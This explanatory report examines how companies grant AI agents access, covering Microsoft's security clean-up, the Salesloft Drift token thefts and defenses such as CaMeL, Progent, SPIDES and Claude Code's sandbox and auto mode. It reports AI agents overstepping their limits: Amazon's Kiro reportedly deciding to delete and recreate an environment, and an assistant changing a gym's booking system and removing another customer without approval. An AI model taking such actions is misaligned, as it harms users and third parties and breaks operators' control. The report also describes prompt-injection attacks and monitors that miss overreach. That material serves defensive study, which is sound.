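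Microsoft responded by placing "Durability Architects" in its divisions to make sure each fix had an owner and would last. Teams must now build enforcement into each fix, and software scans for settings that have reverted. Russinovich reports that by February 2025 some improvements, including a mandatory second proof of identity, had remained stable for months. That is encouraging, but it is a short test. According to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*, keeping old risks from returning is harder than removing them. A budget that ends when the last old application is gone would therefore omit a large and permanent part of the cost.

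### Unfinished work in July 2026

In April 2025, five of the initiative's 28 objectives were nearing completion and 11 had made significant progress. In November, five were nearing completion and 12 had made significant progress, according to Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025). Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that had reached their target, three nearing completion and 12 with significant progress. If the total was still 28, the other ten had not made significant progress more than two and a half years into the initiative.

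Microsoft was much closer to finishing the work on employees' sign-ins. By July 2026, phishing-resistant login protected 99.97% of user-device combinations. Employees sign in much the same way, so one solution covers nearly everyone. Applications need different permissions, and somebody has to work out what each one needs before narrowing its access.

Network restrictions were also incomplete at the last detailed count. In November 2025, Microsoft was enforcing a new protective perimeter on about 500,000 cloud resources, such as databases and storage accounts. More than 1.1 million were in learning mode, which records connections without blocking them, like the logging mode of Google's simulator. By July 2026, Microsoft had reported network isolation across 1 million resources, but it did not say how many were in each mode.

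Microsoft warned in its September 2024 report that many of its standards would never reach 100%, because the amount of work changes as teams make progress. New applications keep arriving, and as teams improve their inventory, they also find old ones that nobody had counted.

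## How companies give AI agents access today

Microsoft's clean-up of old applications never quite ends because its teams keep creating new ones. AI agents are even easier to create, and each one needs some way into the systems it works with. Companies usually provide it in one of four ways:

- The agent uses an employee's login.
- The agent shares a service account, meaning an account for software instead of a person, with other agents or programs.
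- The agent holds a long-lived key, a string of characters that opens a system to anyone who presents it.
- The agent has its own identity and receives narrow permissions that expire when its task is done.

These can overlap. For example, if the key belongs to an employee's account, the agent has all of that employee's permissions, and so does anyone who copies the key.

### A borrowed login

The invoice company chose this arrangement when it let its agent use the clerk's account. It takes minutes to set up, because the account already exists and nobody has to decide what the agent may do. A mistake by the agent can affect everything the clerk has access to, and the log records it under her name.

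In a better version, the employee keeps her login and the agent gets a token that lets it act for her. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends tokens that identify both the agent and the user, according to the Australian research firm ADAPT. Anyone reading the log can then tell the agent's actions from hers, but the agent may still have every permission she has.

Employees often have more access than they realize. Microsoft's assistant Copilot can find files that its user has permission to open, including files that colleagues shared with the whole company years ago. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey by Syskit, which sells tools for managing access in Microsoft 365. In the survey, 41% of organizations had left sites on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, open to all staff, and 33% had files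 shared with "Everyone". Few employees would come across such files, but an assistant searching for an answer may well find them.

### The Kiro disruption at Amazon

In December 2025, an AI agent with borrowed permissions was involved in a 13-hour disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The *Financial Times* first reported the incident, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to an AWS system, and Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

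Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS* relays the newspaper's explanation that this was possible because Kiro inherited its supervising engineer's permissions, which were broader than intended.

In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

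The accounts also differ about a second outage. According to The Decoder, several Amazon employees told the *Financial Times* about an incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute seems to be about which division it affected.

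Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame a setting rather than the product, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. But Amazon and the newspaper agree that someone had more access than intended. In its rebuttal, Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but doesn't say how long it lasted or whether Kiro deleted the environment.

Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but most engineers would hesitate before deleting a system that customers were using. A company that grants engineers broad permissions relies partly on that hesitation, and it cannot rely on it as much when an agent inherits those permissions. Even if the access settings were the cause, as Amazon maintains, the same settings can be more dangerous with an agent than with a person.

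Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use. Accounts based on the *Financial Times* story differ on whether changes to these systems normally needed a second person's approval before then. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that no review was mandatory, while Cord Cutters News reports that excess permissions let Kiro bypass the usual sign-off. Amazon says the new rule covers production access in general, so engineers who never use Kiro may also spend time on reviews.

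### A shared service account

Suppose the invoice company adds two more agents, one that orders office supplies and one that prepares spending reports. The IT department already has a service account for automated jobs, so it lets all three agents use it. Somebody had to request and approve the account once, but giving each additional agent access takes almost no work.

The account needs the permissions for all three jobs, so every agent gets all of those permissions. A supplier's email that tricks the invoice agent could then make it order equipment or read another department's spending. The log would show the account's name but not which agent had used it. If the company disabled the account to stop the attack, it would also stop the other two agents and any nightly program that used the account.

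Shared accounts are also hard to narrow later. Before removing a permission, an administrator has to find out which of the programs using the account need it, and may leave it in place if nobody is sure. Google found the same dependence on ambient privilege in its long tail, and here it can develop within a single account.

### A long-lived key

A key takes about as little work as a shared account. An administrator copies it into the agent's settings, or approves a connection with a click, and the agent can then work for months without further attention.

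Many of these connections use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application access without revealing a password. The application receives an access token, which may last only an hour, and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. A connection with a refresh token therefore amounts to standing access until someone revokes it.

A mistake by the agent can affect anything the key gives access to. An attacker who copies the key gets the same access without having to trick the agent.

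### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift, a chat product owned by the sales software company Salesloft, has an AI agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites. Many Drift customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records about their own customers, and Drift held the tokens for those connections.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* publishes the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, and Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, describe what the thieves did with the tokens:

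1. Between March and June 2025, an intruder got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, downloaded material and added a guest user.
2. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections.
3. From August 8 to at least August 18, the intruder used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems, and searched it for passwords and keys to other services.
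4. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that the thefts may have affected. The intruder also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens worked only for accounts that had been specifically connected to Drift, so the intruder could not use them to read the rest of each company's email.

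Cloudflare, which provides network and security services, published an unusually detailed account of what it lost (Cloudflare, 2025). It used Drift so that website visitors could contact it. But the stolen credential let the intruder list every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce system and read the text of its customer support cases. On August 17 the intruder copied that text in just over three minutes. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare six days later.

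Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support requests, so Cloudflare wrote software to search the stolen text and found 104 tokens for its services. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them. It also disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, gradually reconnected them with new credentials and stricter controls, and started replacing those credentials weekly. The original connection had taken little effort to set up, but withdrawing it in a hurry took time from staff in security, IT, product, legal and communications.

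The thieves also targeted Okta, which sells sign-in software and used Drift, but Okta lost nothing. Its logs showed attempts to use a stolen token. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* explains that they failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Many companies don't set such limits. According to CyberScoop, setting them up is manual and often laborious, and it requires help from every vendor involved. A long-lived key therefore takes little effort only if the company skips the work that would make it safer.

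Starting in late October 2025, intruders did much the same with tokens from Gainsight, another service that connects to Salesforce, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*. Okta was a Gainsight customer too, and again avoided a breach.

None of these accounts of the Drift thefts describes a mistake by Drift's AI. The intruder stole the tokens from the company behind the product, and an ordinary contact form with the same connection would have been just as useful to the intruder. The incident is good evidence of the harm standing access can cause, but there is little to learn from it about how agents behave.

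Shorter-lived tokens might not have stopped the thefts either, because an intruder inside Drift's systems might have been able to take new ones as the old ones expired. Limiting the tokens to the few records that a website chat needs would have protected Cloudflare's support cases however long the tokens lasted.

### An agent with its own identity

On May 1, 2026, CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on AI agents with the NSA and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the fullest official description so far of what the fourth arrangement requires.

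The agencies illustrate the danger with an invented company much like the invoice company. The invented company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and evaluates the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The log attributes the attacker's actions to a trusted agent, which delays detection.

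To prevent this, the agencies want every agent to be a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. The company keeps a registry of approved agents, regularly compares it with the agents running, and refuses access to any agent that isn't listed.

Under this approach, when a supplier asks the invoice company about an unpaid bill, the agent could prove its identity and ask to read that supplier's invoices. A central policy service would check the request against the agent's role and issue a credential that expires when the job is complete. If the agent tried to change the supplier's bank details, it would have to make a separate request, which the policy service would refuse. The agencies also want a person to approve any action with serious consequences, and they want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions those are.

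The agent can now reach only one supplier's invoices, and only for a few minutes, which limits the damage from a mistake. It could still quote the wrong amount or include something in its reply that the supplier shouldn't see.

The agencies give no cost figures, but much of the work is easy to identify. Someone has to register the agent, become its owner and work out what access each of its tasks needs. The payment system has to support permissions as narrow as "read this supplier's invoices". The policy service has to check a request every time the agent acts, and somebody has to investigate when it wrongly refuses one.

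A company that has finished a zero-trust migration may already have the policy service and the identity system. The agencies recommend managing agents within existing security frameworks, including zero trust, rather than as a separate discipline. Most of the cost of connecting these systems would then come with the first agent, and later agents would cost less. But someone would still have to work out the permissions for each new task.

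The guidance contains several other rules about privileges:

- Agents should never have broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.
- Agents with different functions should be separate, and none should be able to change its own privileges.
- A new agent should start with little access and gain more as its operators learn how it behaves.
- Agents should have no write access to the logs that record their actions.

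The agencies go further and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The invoice agent might not qualify, since suppliers' correspondence can contain bank details. For repetitive work, the agencies suggest that organizations also consider simplifying the process or dropping it. The advice is not binding, and its examples are hypothetical. The agencies don't estimate how often the failures they describe occur or how much useful work a company would give up by following the advice.

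In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) connected the guidance to a case that ABC News had reported. Without the user's explicit approval, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes outside the permitted period. Also without that approval, it removed another customer from a waiting list, and could not reverse this. As with Kiro, the permissions were probably partly at fault, because a gym member shouldn't be able to remove someone else from a waiting list, with or without an agent.

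### How common each arrangement is

Evidence on what most companies do comes mainly from surveys, several of them paid for by security companies. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted for Cequence Security. EMA questioned 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

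Only 3% of respondents said that agents shared credentials or inherited them from a user or service account. 54.5% said they required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, while 32.2% had the rule but enforced it inconsistently. If these answers are accurate, shared or inherited credentials are rarely official policy, but agents in about a third of organizations may be using them in violation of the rule.

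The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. More than two-thirds said their organizations could not clearly distinguish an AI agent's actions from a person's. Aembit, which sells access management for software and agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

A unique identity also doesn't guarantee narrow permissions. In EMA's survey, 32.7% of organizations provisioned agents with least privilege, and 34.2% checked an agent's authorization when it acted. Since 54.5% enforced unique identities, at least a fifth did so without applying least privilege. These organizations had part of the fourth arrangement in place, but a mistake could still affect systems the agent didn't need to access.

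In Syskit's survey of 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at US and British organizations with 500 or more employees, 9% let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it. EMA's figure was 3%, but the two questions differ. An agent can have its own identity and still receive a copy of its creator's permissions.

Abandoned agents are another source of standing access. About 30% of the agent pilots in EMA's survey had stopped for good or paused indefinitely. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, many had credentials that nobody cleaned up. These leftover credentials resemble the forgotten test account that intruders used to reach Microsoft's email. They may be hard to find, since 47% of respondents had no reliable inventory of their agents.

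### Confidence and practice

Three of the 2026 surveys asked people how confident they were in their controls and what they did in practice. In October, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported on the third, which covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers.

| Survey | What respondents believed | What they did or could do |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed | 32.7% provisioned agents with least privilege |
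| Syskit | 91% were confident they could see which agents were active and what they could reach | 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access |
| October survey | 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes |

The gap is large in all three, but the wording explains part of it. Respondents who are "somewhat confident" may still have doubts, yet Cequence Security drops the qualifier in its press release and writes that 94% "are confident". SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* describes the same answer as "at least moderate confidence". Syskit's two figures don't contradict each other, because a company can see what its agents can reach without having a formal policy about it.

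EMA's most quoted result is that 65% had seen an agent act outside its "intended scope or authorized access" (TechInformed's wording). That phrase covers two kinds of failure. In the first, an agent uses access it has in an unwanted way. The *Financial Times* described a case of this, in which Kiro deleted an environment. In the second, an agent gets around a restriction, and the company then has to repair the restriction, not just narrow the agent's permissions.

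The 65% also includes near misses. While 29% of organizations reported a measurable effect, 36% caught the problem before it did material harm, perhaps in some cases because a control worked. The figure counts organizations, not agents or tasks, so it can't show how likely any one agent is to exceed its limits. A company with 500 agents has far more chances to see a failure than a company with five.

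Just over a third of EMA's respondents knew of no such event. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 8% said that their agents never exceed their intended permissions. The two surveys had different samples and asked different questions, and it is easier to say that you know of no violation than that none ever happens. Some of EMA's respondents may also have missed violations, since 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what an agent had done in the past 30 days.

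In Syskit's survey, 43% of respondents had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing before deploying AI tools such as Copilot on their Microsoft 365 data. The other 57% had done a partial review or none, so the headline's claim that most organizations "skip" reviews is too strong. The question also covers assistants that only search and summarize, as well as agents that act.

In the October survey, 70% of respondents said that AI in their organizations now decides and acts alone in cases that required a person's approval a year earlier. A company could truthfully have said this if it let an agent reset passwords alone but still required approval for every payment. About three in ten would let an agent change a production environment without anyone checking its work, which is close to what reportedly happened with Kiro.

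### What the sponsors sell

Cequence sells protection for applications and AI agents, Syskit sells access governance, and Aembit sells identity controls. In its survey, each company found a shortage of roughly what it sells. Illumio sells software that limits how far an intruder can move inside a network, and its vice president Raghu Nandakumara comments on the October results in Zorz's article.

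The numbers can still be accurate, because a sponsor has more influence over the survey's questions and headline findings than over how several hundred people answer. Most respondents, by contrast, are responsible for the controls they describe and have reason to make them look good. So their admissions, such as having no reliable inventory, are more believable than their expressions of confidence.

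These results rely on respondents' own descriptions of agent permissions, not on inspections of them. One security chief may call an agent's access "least privilege" because someone reviewed it a year ago, while another may reject the term because one permission is slightly too broad. EMA's sample also included organizations still evaluating agents, whose answers may describe plans or pilots. The surveys support the conclusion that broad standing access is common in large organizations, but a figure like 32.7% is only a rough estimate.

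A survey by Apono, which sells tools for managing privileged access, suggests more caution than the other surveys do. According to 24x7 Magazine, 98% of the survey's cybersecurity respondents said that security and data concerns had slowed their agent projects, added review steps or reduced the projects' scope. These findings are compatible with the other surveys, because companies can be cautious about some agents and careless with others. But the 98% figure counts a single extra review the same as a year's delay, so it doesn't show how much the caution held projects back.

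## What restricting an agent costs in tests and coding tools

Researchers can measure how much a restriction holds an agent back by giving the agent the same tasks with and without the restriction, then comparing how many it completes, how much computing it uses and how often it has to ask a person.

When a rule blocks a step, the agent can give up, look for another way or ask someone for approval. Giving up leaves the task for an employee, looking for another way uses more computing, and asking takes somebody's time. An organization can trade these burdens against one another, so measuring only one of them may make a restriction look less burdensome than it is.

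### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), defends against prompt injection by having one model choose the actions and another read untrusted text:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores whatever the tools return in variables, so the planning model can refer to an email but never sees its text.
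3. When a step requires understanding that text, the interpreter passes it to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
4. Each piece of data carries a label recording where it came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and stops any call that breaks it.

Suppose the clerk at the invoice company asks the agent to answer a supplier's latest email. The planning model writes a program that opens the email, has the quarantined model find the invoice number, looks up that invoice, has the quarantined model draft a reply, and sends the reply to the supplier.

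If the email contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details, only the quarantined model reads it, not the planning model. The instruction may alter the quarantined model's output, but that model can only return text, and no step in the program changes bank details.

The labels also help where narrow permissions don't, such as when an attacker injects an instruction to email one supplier's invoice to another supplier. If the invoice's label lists who may see it, the interpreter can stop the email. But the payment system has to supply those labels, and somebody has to add them.

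A plan in CaMeL cannot depend on what the tools return, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. If the supplier's email turns out to be about a clause in a contract, the program has no step for opening the contract, so the clerk has to answer the email herself.

### Tasks that restricted agents fail to finish

Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel booking and office work. Kolluri and colleagues report that strict designs, including CaMeL, have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

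*AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, found that CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 29.97% of ordinary tasks. That test used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Writing a complete plan without seeing the data is hard for a weak model, so the figure is a poor guide to how many tasks CaMeL would complete with a current model.

*SPA* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it tests the same agent, another that plans first, with and without data-flow checks. The agent completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks without the checks and 29% with them. The checks stopped about half of all runs, typically because the plan passed data from an untrusted source to a more trusted tool. The invoice agent might do this every time it takes an invoice number from a supplier's email and enters it in the payment system.

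Only about 0.4% of attacks in this test succeeded without the checks, and none succeeded with them. A company that handles large payments might accept losing almost half of its completed tasks to stop those few attacks, but many companies would not.

### Trading failed tasks for approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair to restricted agents. The unrestricted agent in a test acts alone, but a cautious company would have a person approve its consequential actions. For the same security, the restricted agent needs approval only for actions its automatic checks can't clear.

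They compared four agents on AgentDojo on this basis. The ordinary agent needed approval for every consequential action. A second version added data-flow checks. FIDES, an earlier Microsoft design, resembles CaMeL but lets the agent look inside a variable, after which its consequential actions need approval. Prudentia, the new design, also tells the agent what the rules are, so that it can plan around them. These are the results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs:

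| Agent | Tasks completed, unlimited approvals | Tasks completed, no approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with data-flow checks | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

By this measure restrictions save work. Prudentia completed slightly more tasks than the ordinary agent with about a seventh of the approvals.

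Part of the saving comes from asking the user to endorse what the agent has read instead of each action it takes. If a trustworthy email lists ten tasks, an agent that has read it might need ten separate approvals, but Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the email once and then carry out all ten. The user still has to judge the email correctly, and Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of a screen to help with this to future work.

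They also warn that data-flow checks can replace approvals only as a defense against attacks. An agent that misreads a harmless email and pays the wrong invoice may not break any data-flow rule, so a company that uses approvals to catch ordinary mistakes would still need them.

### Results with current models

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to agents that use a web browser. It tests five models newer than GPT-5, which is more than a year old, on 28 linked websites built for the purpose. SPIDES hides untrusted and confidential parts of a page until the agent asks to see them. After the agent looks at a product review, for example, it needs a person's approval before it can click anything on a site where the user may have an account.

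The percentages below are weighted averages of the results that Zverev and colleagues report for two groups of tasks, 56 tasks in all.

| Model | Unrestricted | With SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Three models lost between 5 and 11 percentage points, much less than the agent in *SPA*. Opus 5.5 gained because SPIDES avoided some refusals. Some tasks included passwords or phishing messages, and the model provider's safety filters blocked the unrestricted agent when it read them. SPIDES hid some of that material from the main model. A company whose tasks don't set off such filters shouldn't expect the same gain.

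SPIDES blocked every attack in a harsh test, in which Zverev and colleagues assumed that an attacker controlled the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. But it needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, so an agent that completed 200 tasks a day would ask for about 370 approvals. The researchers also assumed that the user could always tell a safe request from a dangerous one.

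### Extra computing

Zverev and colleagues estimate that a task cost $0.17 to $0.66 without SPIDES, depending on the model, and $0.37 to $1.42 with it, so the restriction roughly doubled the computing bill. Actual bills would probably be lower, because the researchers priced all input at the full rate and providers usually charge less for text that a model has recently processed.

In the Microsoft tests, the relative increase in cost was larger, but the amounts were tiny. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 0.4 cents with basic data-flow checks, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. Most employees earn more than the extra 3.5 cents in ten seconds, so avoiding a single approval could cover that. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce these costs.

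Restrictions also slow agents down. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) compared three defenses on AgentDojo with an undefended agent. Progent, which checks each action against a list of rules, took 1.2 times as long. Tool-Guard, which the paper proposes, took 3.7 times as long, and Drift took 7.3 times as long. A programmer waiting for each result will notice these delays, though a supplier who expects an answer by tomorrow won't.

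### A policy for every task

CaMeL requires a company to rebuild its agent around two models. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an enforcement point, with a list of rules, that a company can insert between an existing agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids the use of a tool and can limit the details, such as who may receive an email. Progent blocks anything that no rule allows.

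Nobody could write such a list by hand for every email the invoice agent answers, so a language model writes it. Suppose the clerk again asks for a reply to a supplier. The first list might allow the agent only to open that supplier's latest email. After the agent reads the email, the model might propose also letting it look up one invoice and reply to one address.

The email could contain an injected instruction, so Progent can't accept the proposal without checking it. An SMT solver, a program that answers questions of formal logic, determines whether the new list would allow anything the old one didn't. Progent applies a narrower list automatically, but a person or a preset rule must approve a wider one. If an injected instruction led the model to propose permission to change bank details, the solver would flag it as an expansion.

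On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on the agent's ability to finish its tasks. That test automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial list of permissions and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of policy updates needed approval, and conclude that the burden on people is low. This figure is a share of updates, not of tasks, so it can't be compared with SPIDES's 1.84 approvals per task. The researchers had also written general rules that let the agents use harmless read-only tools at any time. These rules probably prevented many approval requests, but a company whose read-only tools expose confidential data couldn't give agents such free access to them.

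People therefore still write part of the policy. Shi and colleagues don't report how long they took to write their general rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which seems to discuss an earlier version of Progent, calls writing policies by hand "error-prone", even with Progent's tools for checking them.

### A test on company tasks

AgentDojo's tasks resemble those of a personal assistant. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) is closer to the problem a company faces. It uses 600 written tasks for six departments of an invented firm. Each task has a label listing which of 15 permissions it needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company.

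Noyan compared ways of choosing an agent's permissions before it starts a task, measuring exposure by the permissions agents held and counting riskier ones for more. Compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, giving every agent in a department the same permissions cut total exposure by 27.9%. Adding a small AI model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed increased the reduction to 84.4%.

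Under the restrictions, 23% of the test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Those tasks would fail or wait until somebody granted the missing permission. The 84.4% also counts permissions the system wrongly removed, so it somewhat overstates the benefit.

Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and that very few of the permissions it granted should be unnecessary. No version met both conditions. A version using Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left 11% of tasks without a needed permission but granted more unnecessary access.

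Noyan wrote three further rules by hand from the firm's policy document, and they show how a sensible restriction can block tasks that don't pose the risk it was meant to prevent. One barred agents that could read uploaded files from sending requests to websites, because they could leak a confidential file. Every department's agents could read uploaded files by default. When Noyan applied the rules to the departments' full permissions, without the model that predicts what each task needs, the rules removed web access from all three departments that had it. The rule about uploaded files blocked 28 of the data and analytics department's 90 tasks, though none of the 28 involved an uploaded file.

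The problem was more with the permissions than with the rule. Permission to "read a database" covers both a price list and the payroll, and no rule or model can separate the two until someone splits that permission into narrower ones.

Noyan's test is limited because an AI model generated the labels from the firm's policy, the final test had only 100 tasks, and no agent carried any of them out. A working agent might have found a way to finish some of the 23% without the missing permission, or might have needed permissions that nobody predicted.

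### Why usage logs overstate what an agent needs

Google monitored its employees' traffic to learn what access they needed before restricting it. This method is less reliable for agents, because they often use more access than a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 situations where a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six of the agents chose the more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. If a company based permissions on such an agent's logs, it would keep granting much of the access the agent didn't need.

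Training may reduce the problem. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks, both to finish them and to use no more authority than necessary. On 500 new tasks, excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share of attempts completed safely rose from 64% to 98%. Here restraint didn't reduce the amount of work done. But training only makes misuse less likely, and Tu and Tu say it doesn't replace permission checks or isolation.

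### Approval prompts and sandboxes

Many developers use coding agents every day, so these agents provide evidence from actual use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the developer's own computer. When it launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network.

Each of these approval prompts interrupts the developer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxing as an alternative. A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a program. Claude Code can run commands inside it without asking, but they can change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved servers. Anything beyond the boundary still requires permission.

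Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Restrictions rarely save time as soon as they are in place, but this one does because a single boundary replaces many small decisions.

Sandboxes need upkeep, however. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as "safe but high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability and they don't suit work that needs the network or the rest of the computer. Claude Code's built-in sandbox also covers only commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent's own file tools and its connections to outside services run directly on the computer unless the developer puts the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

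Stronger isolation causes other problems. Anthropic makes another agent, Cowork, for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a technical command. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that takes longer to start than a sandbox. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so nothing worked when the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that handles conversation with the user outside. Companies' security software also can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so their security teams have to rely on logs they collect afterwards.

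### Approval fatigue

Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, which suggests that they think harder about one large decision than about a long series of small ones.

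Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding project without knowing what the study measured. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, and it undermines the SPIDES test's assumption of an ideal user. An agent that asks for 370 approvals a day would pass 50 before noon. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than employees would, and because Anthropic was about to promote an alternative to manual approval. But the rate was low even early on, before the testers had much time to tire.

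Many users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and almost half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that approved some commands in advance. Most of these rules allowed practically anything. These users no longer lose time to approvals, but they have given up most of the protection.

### What automatic approval gives up

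Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has an AI model review the agent's actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing the current project need no review. For riskier actions, the reviewing model receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanation. A quick check passes most actions, and a slower one examines the rest. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

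In the study with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions by its employees' agents.

But in that evaluation auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The reviewer usually identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A developer who reads the command carefully knows whether she meant to allow that. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of important systems.

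Auto mode also leaves the agent's standing access as broad as before, so it does not solve the problem of excessive permissions. An automatic reviewer only makes wrong decisions rarer, whereas a sandbox limits the damage they cause.

The evidence on productivity is weaker. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, but people who choose such a feature may already be the heaviest users. The reviews also use extra computing, though since August Anthropic has not charged for it on most subscription plans.

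### Old systems, missing owners and policy upkeep

Tools in test environments have clear names and documented inputs, and researchers can change anything that gets in the way. Zverev and colleagues, for example, labeled the content of 16 websites themselves. Outside the laboratory, each website's operator would have to add such labels and keep them accurate as pages change. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the information that sites already provide for people with disabilities, but many sites provide it badly. An old payment system with a single login and no labels would need work before any of these designs could protect it.

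A benchmark also comes with the correct answers. Noyan's data lists the permissions each task needs, so a program can count the mistakes. At a company, someone who understands the job has to work out which permissions it needs, and several US agencies could not yet fully identify who or what was using their systems. If an agent has no owner, nobody can say whether a blocked request was an attack or legitimate work, such as preparing the quarterly accounts.

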